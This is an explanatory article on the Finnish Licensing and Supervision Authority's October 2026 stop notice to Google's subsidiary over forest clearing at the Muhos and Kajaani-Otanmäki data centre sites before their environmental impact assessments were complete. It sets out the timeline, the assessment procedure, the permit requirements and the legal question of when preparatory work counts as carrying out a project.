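# Finland's halt to work at Google's data centre sites in Muhos and Kajaani

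## The sites, the company, the agency and the course of events

On 6 October 2026 the Finnish Licensing and Supervision Authority (LVV) told Tuike Finland Oy, a subsidiary of Google, to stop clearing and earthworks at two sites in northern Finland where Google plans to build data centres. One site is in the municipality of Muhos and the other is at Otanmäki, a village in the city of Kajaani. Both projects need an environmental impact assessment (EIA), which identifies a project's likely significant environmental effects before authorities decide on it, and neither assessment was complete. By then the company had felled about 330 hectares of forest at Muhos and just under 200 at Kajaani, but had not started constructing any data centre buildings.

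LVV (Lupa- ja valvontavirasto) issued a stop notice, a written call to suspend the work (in Finnish, a *kehotus*), which most English-language reports call an order. The agency wanted the work to stop immediately, and by 23 October at the latest, and said it would consider binding measures if the company did not comply (Lupa- ja valvontavirasto, 2026).

### Why Google wants data centres in northern Finland

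A data centre is a building, or a group of buildings, housing servers that store data and run online services. The servers run day and night and turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a large centre needs a strong connection to the power grid and a reliable way to remove the heat. The developer is comparing two cooling systems for Muhos, which Pohjois-Pohjanmaan ELY-keskus, the regional state office for North Ostrobothnia, described in its papers on the project. One would use cooling towers supplied with water through pipes in the river Oulujoki. The other would use air cooling, supplemented by water chillers.

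Finland has become one of Europe's main destinations for data centre investment, partly because of its cool climate, low-carbon electricity and government support for AI projects, according to the Reuters article *Finland launches criminal probe into land clearance for Google data centre* (Lehto and Luoma, 2026). The article also reports that opposition to data centres has been less vocal in Finland than in the United States and elsewhere. Fingrid, the grid operator, projects that Finnish electricity consumption could rise by up to 40% in the coming years if every agreed grid connection goes ahead, with AI data centres among the main causes.

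*Muhos, Finland* (2026), Google's page for the project, lists the company's reasons for choosing Muhos as a strong community with a skilled workforce, a business-friendly environment and the prospect of a "hub for the circular economy", meaning the reuse of waste heat and old equipment. The list does not include the climate or the electricity supply. Land was probably also a factor, since the state owned forest parcels of hundreds of hectares in both Muhos and Kajaani and was willing to sell them.

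### Tuike Finland

Tuike Finland is the developer of both projects, and the official papers carry its name rather than Google's. It uses an address in Hamina, a town on the south coast where Google has run a data centre in a former paper mill since 2011.

Tuike Finland was already the developer in an environmental assessment at Hamina in January 2023, and the study plan by Vuorela (2023), in *Ympäristövaikutusten arviointi*, lists a contact person with a google.com address. The company had therefore been through at least the opening stage of the Finnish procedure more than two years before it began the assessments for Muhos and Kajaani. This makes it hard to attribute the events of 2026 to unfamiliarity with the system, although it does not show what the company believed the law allowed on a site before an assessment ends.

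The company hired the engineering consultancy Sweco Finland for the two northern projects. Sweco's study plan for Otanmäki, *Kajaani-Otanmäki palvelinkeskushankkeen YVA-ohjelma* (2025), has a section on keeping certain design solutions secret.

### LVV

LVV is a national agency that began work on 1 January 2026. It covers health and social care, alcohol licensing, early childhood education, schools, occupational safety, rescue services and the environment. It belongs to the administrative branch of the Ministry of Finance, but other ministries steer its work in their own fields.

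LVV (Lupa- ja valvontavirasto) took over the supervision of environmental assessments from the ELY Centres, the regional state offices that had done this work until the end of 2025. In the papers for another data centre, at Pyhäjoki on the west coast, LVV recorded that the North Ostrobothnia ELY Centre had supervised the first stage of the assessment and that LVV had supervised it since 1 January 2026. The North Ostrobothnia centre had also received the study plan for Muhos, and the centre for the Kainuu region had handled the one for Otanmäki in Kajaani. LVV took over both assessments. Felling began in March, the new agency's third month.

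### Muhos and Otanmäki

Muhos lies on the Oulujoki river, roughly 35 kilometres southeast of the city of Oulu. Tuike Finland plans nine data centre buildings and supporting facilities there, on a project area of about 571 hectares. The Natural Resources Institute Finland (Luke), a state research body, gives these figures in its comments on the plans, *Lausuntopyyntö Tuike Finland Oy:n Muhoksen palvelinkeskushankkeen YVA-ohjelmasta* (2025).

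Otanmäki is about 30 kilometres west of central Kajaani and about 90 kilometres from Muhos in a straight line. The site there is smaller, with 405 hectares and eight data centre buildings according to Luke's *Kajaani-Otanmäki Palvelinkeskus -hankkeen YVA-arviointiohjelma* (2025). In its *Lausunto Kajaani-Otanmäki palvelinkeskuksen ympäristövaikutusten arviointiohjelmasta* (2025), the regional council, Kainuun liitto, places the site south of the Kokkolantie road and east of the village, and mentions backup generators for power cuts.

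The felled area was more than half the size of the project area at Muhos and nearly half at Otanmäki. Hong (2026), in *Google told to halt work on Finnish data centers*, reports that an estimated 250,000 trees were felled.

### The land sale and the investment plan

Google acquired the land from the Finnish state. On 28 November 2024 the government gave Metsähallitus, the state enterprise that manages the country's public forests, permission to sell four parcels in Muhos and Kajaani. Metsähallitus (2024) put their combined area at about 1,400 hectares and the value of the deal at over 27 million euros, or just over 19,000 euros a hectare. Most of the land had been used for commercial forestry. The two project areas now under assessment total 976 hectares, over 400 hectares less than Google bought.

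The sale needed the government's permission under the act on transfers of state property, which also required Metsähallitus to ask for statements from the ministries of the environment, defence and the interior and from the Finnish Heritage Agency. None of them saw an obstacle, but their statements concerned only the transfer of the land, not construction on it. Metsähallitus sold the parcels as raw land and said that their intended use would require statutory land use planning. It expected Google to decide what to do with them in the light of the planning and permit processes. Google had not made a final investment decision, and its country director, Antti Järvinen, called the purchase "the first step in a long process". Both seller and buyer said publicly, well over a year before the felling, that the decisive approvals were still to come.

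Koley (2026) then announced the investment on 9 September 2026 in *Google deepens its commitment to Finland with a €13 billion investment*, promising 13 billion euros over two years and calling it Google's largest single investment in Europe. English-language reports convert the sum to between 14.6 and 15 billion dollars. According to Xinhua's *Finnish authority halts work at Google data center sites over environmental assessment* (2026), the sum also covers a third new centre at Vaala, a municipality between Muhos and Kajaani, and an expansion of the existing centre at Hamina. The stop notice does not apply to Vaala or Hamina.

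Part of the money is for energy and for what Google calls economic partnerships. Koley, the vice president in charge of the company's global infrastructure, described a 22-year agreement to support extending the life of the Loviisa nuclear power plant, new onshore wind power and a contract for a 94-megawatt battery. Another 31 million euros, spread over four years, is for education and economic growth in Hamina, Kajaani, Muhos and Vaala. Koley did not break down the 13 billion by site, so the announcement does not show how much of it depends on the two suspended projects.

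Koley said the initial construction phase would take place in 2027 and 2028, but tree felling had already started half a year before the announcement. On its Muhos page that September, Google described activity at the site as "limited to preliminary infrastructure development" and said all work complied with the permits it had obtained. LVV began asking questions nine days after the announcement.

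### Timeline

- 28 November 2024: The government permitted Metsähallitus to sell the land in Muhos and Kajaani to Google.
- 1 July 2025: The Kainuu ELY Centre put the EIA programme for Otanmäki, the developer's plan of what to study, on public display until 29 August. The centre's own verdict on the programme, Kainuun ELY-keskus' *Yhteysviranomaisen lausunto ympäristövaikutusten arviointiohjelmasta* (2025), followed on 19 September.
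- 16 September 2025: Tuike Finland started the Muhos assessment by filing its EIA programme with the North Ostrobothnia ELY Centre.
- 29 September 2025: Pohjois-Pohjanmaan ELY-keskus (2025) opened the Muhos programme to public comment until 28 October, with a public meeting in Muhos on 8 October.
- March 2026: Felling began. According to Xinhua, earthmoving and infrastructure work came later.
- April 2026: Tuike Finland asked LVV for a case-specific ruling.
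- 12 August 2026: The municipal manager of Muhos, Kimmo Hinno, told a colleague by email that Google's site was in some trouble with runoff after heavy rain. The Finnish news agency STT obtained the message, and Demokraatti's *STT* (2026) quotes it.
- August 2026: LVV received a report that water carrying sediment was running from the Muhos site into the Oulujoki.
- 9 September 2026: Google announced the 13-billion-euro plan.
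- 18 September 2026: LVV asked Tuike Finland, the municipality of Muhos, the city of Kajaani and the two local building control authorities to explain the work at the sites.
- 28 September 2026: The newspaper *Helsingin Sanomat* reported that Google had felled the forest at Muhos without the assessment, as Peltonen (2026), in *HS*, relayed.
- 6 October 2026: LVV issued the stop notice for both sites and gave the company until 14 October to reply.
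- 7 October 2026: Kaleva's *IL* (2026) reported that the police in Oulu had opened a preliminary inquiry.
- 14 October 2026: Google said that it would resume work only after the assessments were complete, according to Rahko (2026), in *Google ilmoittaa jatkavansa töitä Muhoksella ja Kajaanissa vasta ympäristövaikutusten arvioinnin valmistuttua*.
- 29 October 2026: The police announced a criminal investigation into the work at Muhos.
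- 5 November 2026: Tuike Finland had more time to deliver its report on water management at Muhos, wrote Rahko (2026), in *Google sai lisäaikaa Muhoksen vesienhallintaselvityksen toimittamiseen*.
- 24 November 2026: LVV announced its view that the company could carry out the water management works that were strictly necessary at Muhos. Everything else remained suspended, as Demokraatti's *LVV* (2026) reported.
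- December 2026: The police have promised an update on the investigation for this month.

Published accounts disagree about the April request. According to Peltonen's headline, which follows *Helsingin Sanomat*, Google was trying to get an exemption for the felling. On 6 November STT also wrote of an exemption, which would have allowed permit decisions on the felling without the assessment, but it withdrew the word on 25 November. According to the correction, Kaleva's *Oikaisu* (2026), Tuike Finland asked for a case-specific ruling instead. The wording matters because a company that seeks an exemption seems to accept that a prohibition applies to it, whereas one that seeks a ruling may only be asking whether it does. STT corrected only its own story, but its corrected wording is safer to follow. Either way, the request came after the first trees were felled in March.

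Google responded on 14 October that it would keep the sites closed for the whole winter, and maintained that it had not deliberately done wrong, according to Rahko and Kallio (2026), in *Google keskeyttää työmaansa koko talveksi ja väittää yhä, ettei toiminut tahallaan väärin*. All Things Nordic's *Google’s Finnish Data-centre Expansion Has Become an Environmental Test Case* (2026) reported the next day that the company had also apologised.

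The police are investigating only the Muhos site, as a possible case of environmental degradation. LVV's request for an investigation was one of five received by the police in Oulu, according to Telecompaper's *Finnish police probe potential environmental degradation at Google data centre project site*. The investigation is expected to be completed in 2027, according to Rahko (2026) in *Poliisi aloittaa rikostutkinnan Googlen Muhoksen datakeskushankkeesta*.

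The date when work can restart is less clear. Xinhua wrote in October that both assessments should be complete later in the year, but LVV expected only the EIA reports, in which the developer describes its studies, to be ready during 2026. An assessment ends later, when the supervising authority gives its reasoned conclusion on the project's significant effects. The project also needs permits, and an LVV spokesperson told Lehto and Luoma that it was unclear how long the agency might take to grant them.

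## What an environmental impact assessment requires

An environmental impact assessment is a public study that a project's developer has to make. In Finland, the EIA Act (252/2017) governs the procedure. Its aims are to have planners and decision-makers take environmental effects into account consistently, and to give everyone more information and more opportunity to take part (Suomen säädöskokoelma, *Laki ympäristövaikutusten arviointimenettelystä*, 2017). The Act defines environmental effects broadly, to include direct and indirect effects on people's health, living conditions and comfort as well as on soil, water, air and climate.

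The developer commissions the studies and writes the documents. The supervising authority, formerly the ELY Centre and now LVV, checks them. Residents, associations and other public bodies can comment.

### The procedure step by step

Tuike Finland described the procedure and its time limits in the EIA programme that Sweco drew up for the Otanmäki site, Tuike Finland's *Palvelinkeskus, Kajaani-Otanmäki* (2025). The steps are:

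1. The developer writes an EIA programme and files it with the supervising authority, which officially starts the procedure. The programme describes the project, its alternatives and the present state of the area, and sets out which effects the developer will study and how.
2. The authority announces the programme and puts it on public display for 30 days, or for up to 60 days if there is a special reason. Residents and interest groups can send opinions, and the authority asks other public bodies for statements.
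3. Within a month of the end of the hearing, the authority gives the developer its own statement on the programme.
4. The developer carries out the studies, following both the programme and the authority's statement.
5. The developer presents the results in an EIA report.
6. The authority puts the report on display, again for 30 to 60 days, and collects opinions and statements on it.
7. Within two months of the end of the second hearing, the authority gives its reasoned conclusion, which ends the assessment.
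8. Permit authorities use the report and the reasoned conclusion when they decide on the project's permits.

Before the first step, the developer can ask for a preliminary meeting with the authorities to coordinate the assessment with land use planning and permits. Tuike Finland had such a meeting for each site.

The time limits apply to the hearings and the authority, but the developer largely decides how long the studies take, and they are usually the longest part. For Otanmäki, Tuike Finland expected the authority's statement in September 2025 and planned to file the report at the end of 2026, more than a year later. Once a report is on display, the second hearing and the authority's two months take at most three to four months in total. This fits the company's plan to finish the assessment in early 2027.

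The EIA report must cover construction, operation and possible demolition. It must describe the present environment and how it would probably develop without the project, compare the effects of the alternatives, and propose ways to avoid or reduce significant harm. The developer must also state the main uncertainties and explain how it took the authority's statement on the programme into account. The authority checks whether the report is adequate before drawing its conclusion.

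### The difference between an assessment and a permit

The assessment procedure produces information for decisions but does not decide on the project or its permits, as Tuike Finland stated in the programme. A developer with a favourable conclusion still needs every permit the project requires, and an unfavourable conclusion does not in itself stop the project.

Under the Act, an authority may not grant a permit for the project until it has the EIA report and the reasoned conclusion. It must make sure that the conclusion is still up to date, and the conclusion may need updating first if circumstances have changed. The authority must also explain in the permit decision how it took both documents into account.

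The two data centres need several such decisions. The Muhos data centre needs an environmental permit because the combined fuel power of its backup generators exceeds 50 megawatts, according to the statement on the Muhos programme by the ELY Centre for North Ostrobothnia (Pohjois-Pohjanmaan ELY-keskus). The Finnish Safety and Chemicals Agency (Tukes) decides on large-scale diesel storage. At Otanmäki, the first building alone would stay below the 1,000-tonne limit for a chemicals permit, according to Tuike Finland, but several buildings together would exceed it. The company will also need building permits and, if it cools the servers with water from the lake Oulujärvi, probably a water permit.

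The municipality handles land use planning in a separate process that runs alongside the assessment. In a September 2025 statement, the ELY Centre for Kainuu (Kainuun ELY-keskus) said that the Otanmäki site must have a local detailed plan before an authority can grant the environmental permit. The city of Kajaani was still preparing that plan at the time.

LVV gives the reasoned conclusions and, as the state authority for environmental and water permits, will also decide on some of the permits that depend on them.

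### Why a data centre falls under the Act

Annex 1 of the EIA Act lists the types of project that always need an assessment. For both Muhos and Otanmäki, the ELY Centres cited point 7a, which covers boiler and power plants with a fuel power of at least 300 megawatts. The data centres fall under this point because the combined fuel power of their backup generators exceeds that threshold.

Fuel power is the rate at which the generators consume fuel energy at full load. It is higher than their electrical output because the engines lose much of that energy as heat. If a diesel generator converts around 40% of the fuel's energy into electricity, 300 megawatts of fuel power corresponds to about 120 megawatts of electricity.

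The generators would rarely run outside power cuts. Tuike Finland planned to test each one for 30 to 60 minutes at a time, for a total of five to ten hours a year. However, the limit applies to the generators' capacity, regardless of how long they run.

The company said that the planned capacity at Otanmäki was well above 300 megawatts, but treated the exact figure as a trade secret. It also withheld the number of generators, the amount of fuel storage, the capacity of the cooling equipment and the exact floor area of the buildings, but offered to give these details to authorities on request. The programme for Muhos gave no figure for electricity consumption, and the regional branch of the Finnish Association for Nature Conservation estimated it at 1 to 1.3 gigawatts. Pohjois-Pohjanmaan ELY-keskus told the company to include electricity consumption and the number, size and location of the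 generators in the EIA report.

A data centre project in Forssa, in southern Finland, came under the Act through the same 300-megawatt limit. A project that is not on the list can also need an assessment if it is likely to have significant effects comparable to those of listed projects. The authority decides case by case whether such a project needs one, as it did for the data centre that the company atNorth planned in Kouvola, in southeastern Finland. The need for an assessment was never in question at Muhos or Otanmäki, and Tuike Finland itself wrote in the Otanmäki programme that the project required the procedure.

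### The Muhos and Otanmäki projects

The table compares the two projects and the first stage of their assessments.

| | Muhos | Kajaani-Otanmäki |
|---|---|---|
| Project area | 571 hectares | 405 hectares |
| Data centre buildings | 9 | 8 |
| Source of cooling water, if used | River Oulujoki | Lake Oulujärvi |
| Preliminary meeting | 13 August 2025 | 18 June 2025 |
| EIA programme filed | 16 September 2025 | 25 June 2025 |
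| Length of first hearing | 30 days | 60 days |
| Statements received | 16 | 17 |
| Opinions received | 3 | 8 |
| Authority's statement | 28 November 2025 | 19 September 2025 |

The Otanmäki hearing was longer because it fell in the summer holidays. Interest there was also greater. Kainuun ELY-keskus counted 67 people at the public meeting in person, including officials and company representatives, and 24 online. The Muhos meeting drew eight people in person, excluding officials and company representatives, and 26 online.

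The Muhos area consisted largely of drained peatland, young forest, clear-cuts and seedling stands. Nobody lived there, but 18 permanent homes and 15 holiday homes were within a kilometre. At Otanmäki, the nearest village houses were about 150 metres from the site boundary. That site includes the disused Vuorokas mine, and Tuike Finland had not yet confirmed exactly where the old tunnels were.

Tuike Finland proposed the same alternatives for both projects: not building the data centre, cooling it with water or air, and constructing one building at a time or several at once.

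Water cooling uses less electricity than air cooling but far more water. About 70% of the water evaporates, and the company would return the remaining 30% to the lake or river, slightly more concentrated. The pace of construction affects how long neighbours would live next to a building site. At Otanmäki, Tuike Finland estimated that construction would take 15 to 20 years with one building at a time, or 6 to 10 years with several at once.

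The alternatives did not include a different site or fewer buildings, so only the option of not building would have left the whole area as it was. Pohjois-Pohjanmaan ELY-keskus reminded the company that it could add alternatives as the work went on, and asked it to explain how it had chosen the existing ones.

### What the ELY Centres asked the company to add

Both centres accepted the programmes as a basis for the assessments. Kainuun ELY-keskus said the Otanmäki programme was clear and met the legal requirements. Pohjois-Pohjanmaan ELY-keskus judged that the Muhos programme mostly met the requirements, but found gaps in the plans for studying effects on people, local businesses, vegetation, birds, large predators, fish and surface water.

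#### Forest and species

At Muhos, the ELY Centre wanted the report to state how much forest the project would destroy and how much of the area was peatland. The company had to calculate the effect on carbon sinks and stocks and look for ways to limit emissions from the soil. The centre also asked for an assessment of indirect effects on vegetation, such as changes at the edges of the remaining forest, changes in water flow, and sediment washing off the site. It suggested that the company could look into ecological compensation for lost forest and biodiversity.

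Surveys in 2024 found a breeding site of the moor frog in ponds within the Muhos project area. The Nature Conservation Act prohibits destroying or degrading such a site. Goshawks and honey buzzards had nests near the area, and Pohjois-Pohjanmaan ELY-keskus warned that damaging nests these birds use repeatedly is illegal even outside the breeding season. It asked for a separate assessment of both bird species. It also asked for a better assessment of the lynx, because it was unsure whether the company's survey method could show how important the area was to large predators.

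A single year of fieldwork also might not fully show what lived in the forest. Luke had pointed out that the number of grouse at their display grounds varies from year to year, and a local resident reported an old capercaillie display ground on the planned route of the cooling water pipe. The centre told the company to take both comments into account.

Surveys at Otanmäki had found 12 patches of valuable habitat in the project area, mostly pine mires in a natural or nearly natural state, but no moor frog breeding sites. Kainuun ELY-keskus was mainly concerned with ecological connections, the routes animals use to move between habitats. The company had not explained in the programme how it would assess these connections, so the centre asked it to describe its method and consider barriers that construction might create. Power lines planned in the same area could add to the effect on these routes.

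#### Soil and rock

According to the regional environmental authority in Oulu, a belt of black shale runs across the Muhos site from northwest to southeast. Black shale can contain a lot of sulphur. When digging or quarrying exposes it to air and water, it can produce acid and release metals into the runoff. The authority called a geological and geochemical study of the belt essential and found that the programme lacked one.

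The Geological Survey of Finland added that sulphur from the shale might also be present in the soil above it, and that the site lay close to an area of acid sulphate soils, which can cause similar problems. Pohjois-Pohjanmaan ELY-keskus agreed with both and said the company should map the black shale and the acid sulphate soils, assess their effects and present measures to keep them from harming the water.

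The bedrock at Otanmäki contains ore minerals. Tuike Finland planned to quarry and crush rock there to level the site, and Kainuun ELY-keskus asked it to check the rock for sulphide minerals before using it as building material. ELY-keskus also asked for a rough estimate of how much soil and rock the project would need. The company had already noted two places in the old mining area that needed to be investigated for contaminated soil, and planned to remove any it found where it intended to build.

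#### Water

Most of the public comments at Otanmäki were about cooling water. The programme gave a maximum consumption of about 40 million cubic metres a year, but at the public meeting the company's consultant corrected this to 20 million for the water-cooled alternative. All eight written opinions, including one submitted on behalf of 23 people and a local fishing association, raised concerns about the water intake. Their main objection was to its location in Vuottolahti, a shallow bay of Oulujärvi. One opinion said the water at the planned intake was only 2 to 2.5 metres deep in summer and warned that pumping under the ice would stir up old mining pollutants from the bottom.

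Kainuun ELY-keskus recommended that the company study other routes for the pipe, including those that residents had proposed. It advised the company to analyse the water and sediment at the intake and outlet during the assessment, although this was not strictly necessary until the company applied for a water permit. Early analysis would reduce the risk of having to move the pipes later. The centre also asked the company to assess the chemicals in the returned water.

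At Muhos, planned water consumption was also about 20 million cubic metres a year, according to the regional council. The company had not explained its choice of intake on the Oulujoki and had not planned to compare other places. Pohjois-Pohjanmaan ELY-keskus asked it to explain the choice and compare alternatives where possible, and to assess the effects at different seasons and flows, including the effects on ice. The fisheries authority had found that the assessment programme did not explain at all how the project might affect fish, and the ELY-keskus required the assessment report to do so.

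The comments on runoff are more relevant to the work that began in 2026 than those on cooling water, which would matter only once the data centres were operating. For Muhos, the company promised to model stormwater, the rain and meltwater that runs off the site, and to prepare a plan for managing it. The ELY Centre objected that the programme did not explain how the company would prepare the model and plan or use them in the assessment. It asked the company to estimate the area that roofs and asphalt would cover, and to give particular attention to ways of preventing harm to water.

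The Otanmäki programme was more detailed on this point. Tuike Finland planned to collect and treat the water during construction before leading it into the streams north of the site. It would build basins for sediment to settle in, fit them with shut-off gates, and take samples under a programme agreed with the authorities. The EIA report would include exact calculations of the amount of water. A local road association warned that these streams lead to the Vimpelinjoki, where pollutants from the mine lay on the riverbed, and asked the company to check whether a sudden increase in flow could move them.

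### What the documents said about starting work

None of the Otanmäki papers gave a date for starting work on the site, though Tuike Finland estimated how long construction would take. When residents asked about the timetable at the public meeting on 14 August 2025, the company could not yet answer. The minutes in the statement by Kainuun ELY-keskus record that only the assessment was under way and that nobody had yet decided to carry out the project.

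In the programme's summary of the law, Tuike Finland wrote that a project's effects must be examined in the assessment procedure before anyone takes measures that are significant for those effects. The company filed the programme in June 2025, about nine months before the first trees were felled. It is therefore difficult to argue that the company understood the assessment only as a condition for permits.

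The rule does not list the measures it covers. The same document gives some indication, since Tuike Finland named earthworks, quarrying and crushing among the main sources of environmental effects during construction. Both ELY Centres repeated that list, and Pohjois-Pohjanmaan ELY-keskus said it agreed. The list does not name felling, although it includes effects on nature and the landscape.

Some expert bodies had made requests that depended on timing. At Muhos, the Geological Survey wanted the black shale mapped more closely before any digging or quarrying. At Otanmäki, Luke proposed a survey of fishing before the project started and again during and after construction. The regional museum, Kainuun museo, asked for a protective zone of at least two metres around an old tar-burning pit, an ancient monument within the site, and said forestry machines must not drive over it.

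In their two statements, the ELY Centres neither said when the company could start clearing the land nor warned it against starting early. This does not amount to permission, because their task at this stage was to judge whether the planned studies were broad and detailed enough, and they had no application to start work in front of them. In both statements, they assumed that the company would study the sites first and use the results in its plans. Pohjois-Pohjanmaan ELY-keskus wrote that it should be possible to drop solutions during the assessment if they proved unworkable or caused serious conflict.

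When felling began in March 2026, the authority had given its statement on the assessment programme for both projects, but neither had reached the EIA report stage. Permits cannot be granted before the reasoned conclusion, but that ban could not by itself prevent work that needed no permit. The legality of such work depends on whether felling and soil stripping already count as significant measures in carrying out the project.

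## Preparatory work and carrying out a project

By October 2026, Tuike Finland had felled trees at the two sites. According to Lupa- ja valvontavirasto (LVV), it had also stripped topsoil, built site roads and storage areas, altered ditches and culverts, and made arrangements for stormwater. LVV based this on accounts it had requested in September, and described the work at both sites in a single list. The list gives no areas or lengths, so it does not show how much ground the company stripped at either site.

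Google confirmed to the public broadcaster Yle that it had felled 330 hectares of forest at Muhos and just under 200 at Kajaani, according to Demokraatti's *Esitutkinta ympäristön turmelemisesta Googlen datakeskustyömaalla* (2026).

### Work at Muhos

The felling at Muhos began in March, and *Helsingin Sanomat* found from satellite data that it continued until August (Demokraatti, *Muhoksen Google-työmaahakkuilta puuttui vaikutusarviointi*, 2026).

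Some of the felling took place after LVV had told Tuike Finland that it needed an assessment. The company's request for a ruling was dated 30 April, according to Peltonen. LVV replied in May that the company had to go through the normal procedure, partly because of the size of the felling, so no separate ruling was necessary. When *Helsingin Sanomat* later asked Sari Myllyoja, a head of unit at LVV, whether the company had felled the forest without an assessment despite that reply, she said it rather looked that way. The published accounts do not show how much of the 330 hectares was felled in the weeks before the reply and how much in the months after it.

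The estimate of 250,000 felled trees, which Hong credits to the *Guardian*, covers only Muhos and works out at about 760 trees per hectare. Much of the area was young forest and seedling stands, so the total depends on the minimum size of tree counted. The number of hectares is a better measure of the extent of the work.

Earthmoving followed the felling, but its start date is less clear. Tuike Finland told LVV that the Muhos building control authority confirmed in June that it had received the company's notification and that work could begin. A photograph in Kaleva's *Luonnonsuojeluliitto* (2026) shows that earthworks were under way by 17 September.

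Tapani Veistola, chief operating officer of the Finnish Association for Nature Conservation, said in October that the Muhos site was "not a forest any more" but "a sand area" (China Daily, *Finland pauses Google data center construction*, 2026). His association had asked LVV to stop the work, so he was not a neutral observer, but his description is consistent with LVV's finding that the company had stripped topsoil.

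Google said in the same article that its plans included planting trees on 130 hectares at Muhos. That is about two-fifths of the felled area, although Google did not say whether it would plant only on felled land.

### Work at Otanmäki

Fewer dates are available for Otanmäki. Xinhua reports that tree clearing began in March but does not give separate dates for the two sites. In mid-September, LVV still had to check how large an area had been felled at Otanmäki.

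After the felling, the company planned to blast and crush rock in Kajaani as part of digging, filling and compaction to prepare for a future construction project. In Kajaanin kaupunki's *Päätös Tuike Finland Oy:n ympäristönsuojelulain 118 §:n mukaisesta ilmoituksesta* (2026), dated 6 August, the city's acting chief environmental inspector accepted the company's notification of this temporary noisy work. The city allowed it on weekdays between 10 August and 27 September.

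Tuike Finland estimated blasting noise at 115 decibels ten metres away. The nearest homes were 400 to 600 metres away, in the Vuorokas residential area. The notification was on public display for four weeks in July and early August, and nobody objected. The city set conditions on working hours, noise, vibration, dust and fuel storage. Its list of the provisions it had applied did not include the EIA Act.

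The decision is evidence of what the city accepted, but it does not prove that the company did all the work. LVV's list of what had happened at the sites does not mention blasting or crushing, although the agency wanted both suspended.

One of the conditions limited crushing to 49 days. A movable crusher that operates in one place for 50 days or more needs an environmental permit, which the company could not get before the assessment's reasoned conclusion. A shorter period of crushing could go ahead on the basis of a notification. Microsoft's *Espoo datacenter project updates* gives the same 49-day maximum in the timetable for a data centre near Helsinki, so the limit does not in itself show that the company was trying to avoid the rules.

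### What counts as a project

Whether Tuike Finland could do this work before the assessments ended depends on when a developer starts carrying out a project. If that is when the developer lays the foundations of the first building, all the work in 2026 came earlier. If it is when the developer first makes significant changes to the land for the project, Tuike Finland started in March.

The Finnish EIA Act implements EU Directive 2011/92/EU. Its Article 1 defines a project as the execution of construction works or of other installations or schemes, and also as "other interventions in the natural surroundings and landscape", including the extraction of minerals. Work can therefore count as a project even if nothing is built. Felling several hundred hectares of forest and removing the topsoil easily fits this definition.

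The directive requires an assessment only for projects that are likely to have significant effects, before an authority consents to them. For some types of project it lists, including deforestation to convert land to another use, each member state can set thresholds or decide case by case whether an assessment is needed.

In a 2011 case about Brussels airport, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that renewing an operating permit was not a project if it involved no works or interventions that physically altered the site. In *Prenninger* (2018), a case about a power line in Austria, it held that clearing a path through a forest to build and operate the line was deforestation for conversion to another use. The Court thus considered the felling together with the construction it was meant to make possible.

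In an earlier judgment, *Commission v Ireland* (2008), the Court held that a developer may not begin works relating to a project until it has obtained the necessary consent and carried out any assessment the project needs. "Works relating to the project" covers more than the construction of buildings. However, the case concerned Irish planning law, whereas Google relied on forestry rules as a landowner. A directive also binds member states and does not by itself impose duties on companies. LVV therefore needs a basis in the Finnish Act, which authorities and courts interpret in the light of the directive.

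Finnish law provides two possible grounds for requiring an assessment of the felling. Under the first, as Peltonen and Kaleva describe it, the Act requires an assessment when felling permanently removes the trees from a continuous area of more than 200 hectares. This rule treats the felling as a project in its own right, whatever the owner intends to build. The 330 hectares at Muhos are well over the limit if they count as one continuous area. Tuike Finland put the Kajaani figure below 200 hectares, which would keep that felling outside the rule.

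The other basis, which has no minimum area, is the requirement to examine a project's effects before anyone takes measures that are significant for those effects. Both data centres needed an assessment anyway, so this requirement covers the felling and earthworks at Kajaani if they were significant measures in carrying out a data centre project. LVV gave the same reasons for stopping work at both sites and did not mention the 200-hectare limit in its announcement. If Tuike Finland's figure is correct, LVV's case at Kajaani depends on treating the site work as part of the data centre project.

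### LVV's reasons

LVV became more definite during its inquiry. On 18 September it said that the company had begun preparatory work that might have significant environmental effects, according to Demokraatti's *Viranomaiset kiinnostuivat Googlen keskustyömaiden hakkuista* (2026). On 6 October, after receiving the accounts from the company and the municipalities, it said that the work was extensive and did change the environment.

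Tommi Muilu, who heads LVV's environmental department, gave two reasons for stopping the work. The first was that it caused effects that the advance assessment was supposed to identify and evaluate. The second was that large-scale preparatory work can weaken the assessment's power to steer the project and reduce the opportunities to compare alternatives and prevent harm.

LVV also said that the assessment should come before essential preparatory work as well as before decisions on the project. On that view, the agency did not have to show that Google had started building anything.

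Clearing a site can arguably count as carrying out a project even before the developer has decided to build, because the assessment is meant to inform that decision. If developers were free to clear a site before deciding, the most damaging site work could take place while the studies were still under way. Google had not announced its investment when felling began in March and could in principle have kept the land as forest, so a developer in its position could object that it was not yet carrying out a project. But felling affects the forest in the same way whether or not the company later builds a data centre.

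Muilu's point about alternatives applies more to some choices in the two assessments than to others. The choice between water and air cooling is still open because felling hardly affects it. But felling has considerably changed the option of not building, which would have left a forest in place and at Muhos would now leave 330 hectares of cleared land that somebody would have to restore.

The early work also affected the choice between constructing one building at a time and several at once. By building one at a time at Otanmäki, the company could have left trees standing on the later plots for years. If the eight buildings there shared the project area equally, each would have about 50 hectares, so the company had already cleared the equivalent of almost four plots. The same calculation for Muhos gives about five plots out of nine. The comparison is rough, because roads, power lines and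 levelling do not divide evenly between buildings, but it suggests that the company cleared more land than a first building would need. Muilu said only that such work can narrow the alternatives, and LVV did not identify in its announcement any alternative that the company had ruled out.

### The line between suspended and permitted work

China Daily wrote that LVV had ordered the company to stop all preparatory work. The stop notice is narrower than that. It covers preparatory work that significantly changes the environment, and LVV gave these examples:

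- removing trees and topsoil
- excavation, quarrying and crushing
- moving masses of soil
- digging ditches
- building site roads and storage areas.

The company could continue with planning, measurements and soil surveys. It could also do other work, but only if the effects were minor and the site was easy to restore. Noisy work that leaves no trace might still have more than minor effects on neighbours or nesting birds, and a small excavation in a natural mire might be very hard to reverse.

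LVV did not specify an area, digging depth or road length at which work becomes significant. This makes the standard flexible, but a developer has to judge some cases for itself or ask the agency.

#### A borehole

A developer drills a borehole to find out what soil and rock lie under the site. LVV expressly excluded soil surveys from the notice, and a single borehole disturbs very little ground.

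Drilling can be useful for the assessment. The closer mapping of black shale that the Geological Survey wanted at Muhos would be difficult without samples from the ground. The work could be treated differently if the drilling rig needed a wide new track through the forest, because clearing the track would involve removing trees, even though the drilling itself would still be a survey.

#### One access road

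A developer who wanted only to build a single road into the site would have to wait, based on the wording of LVV's announcement. LVV named site roads among the suspended works and made no exception for short ones.

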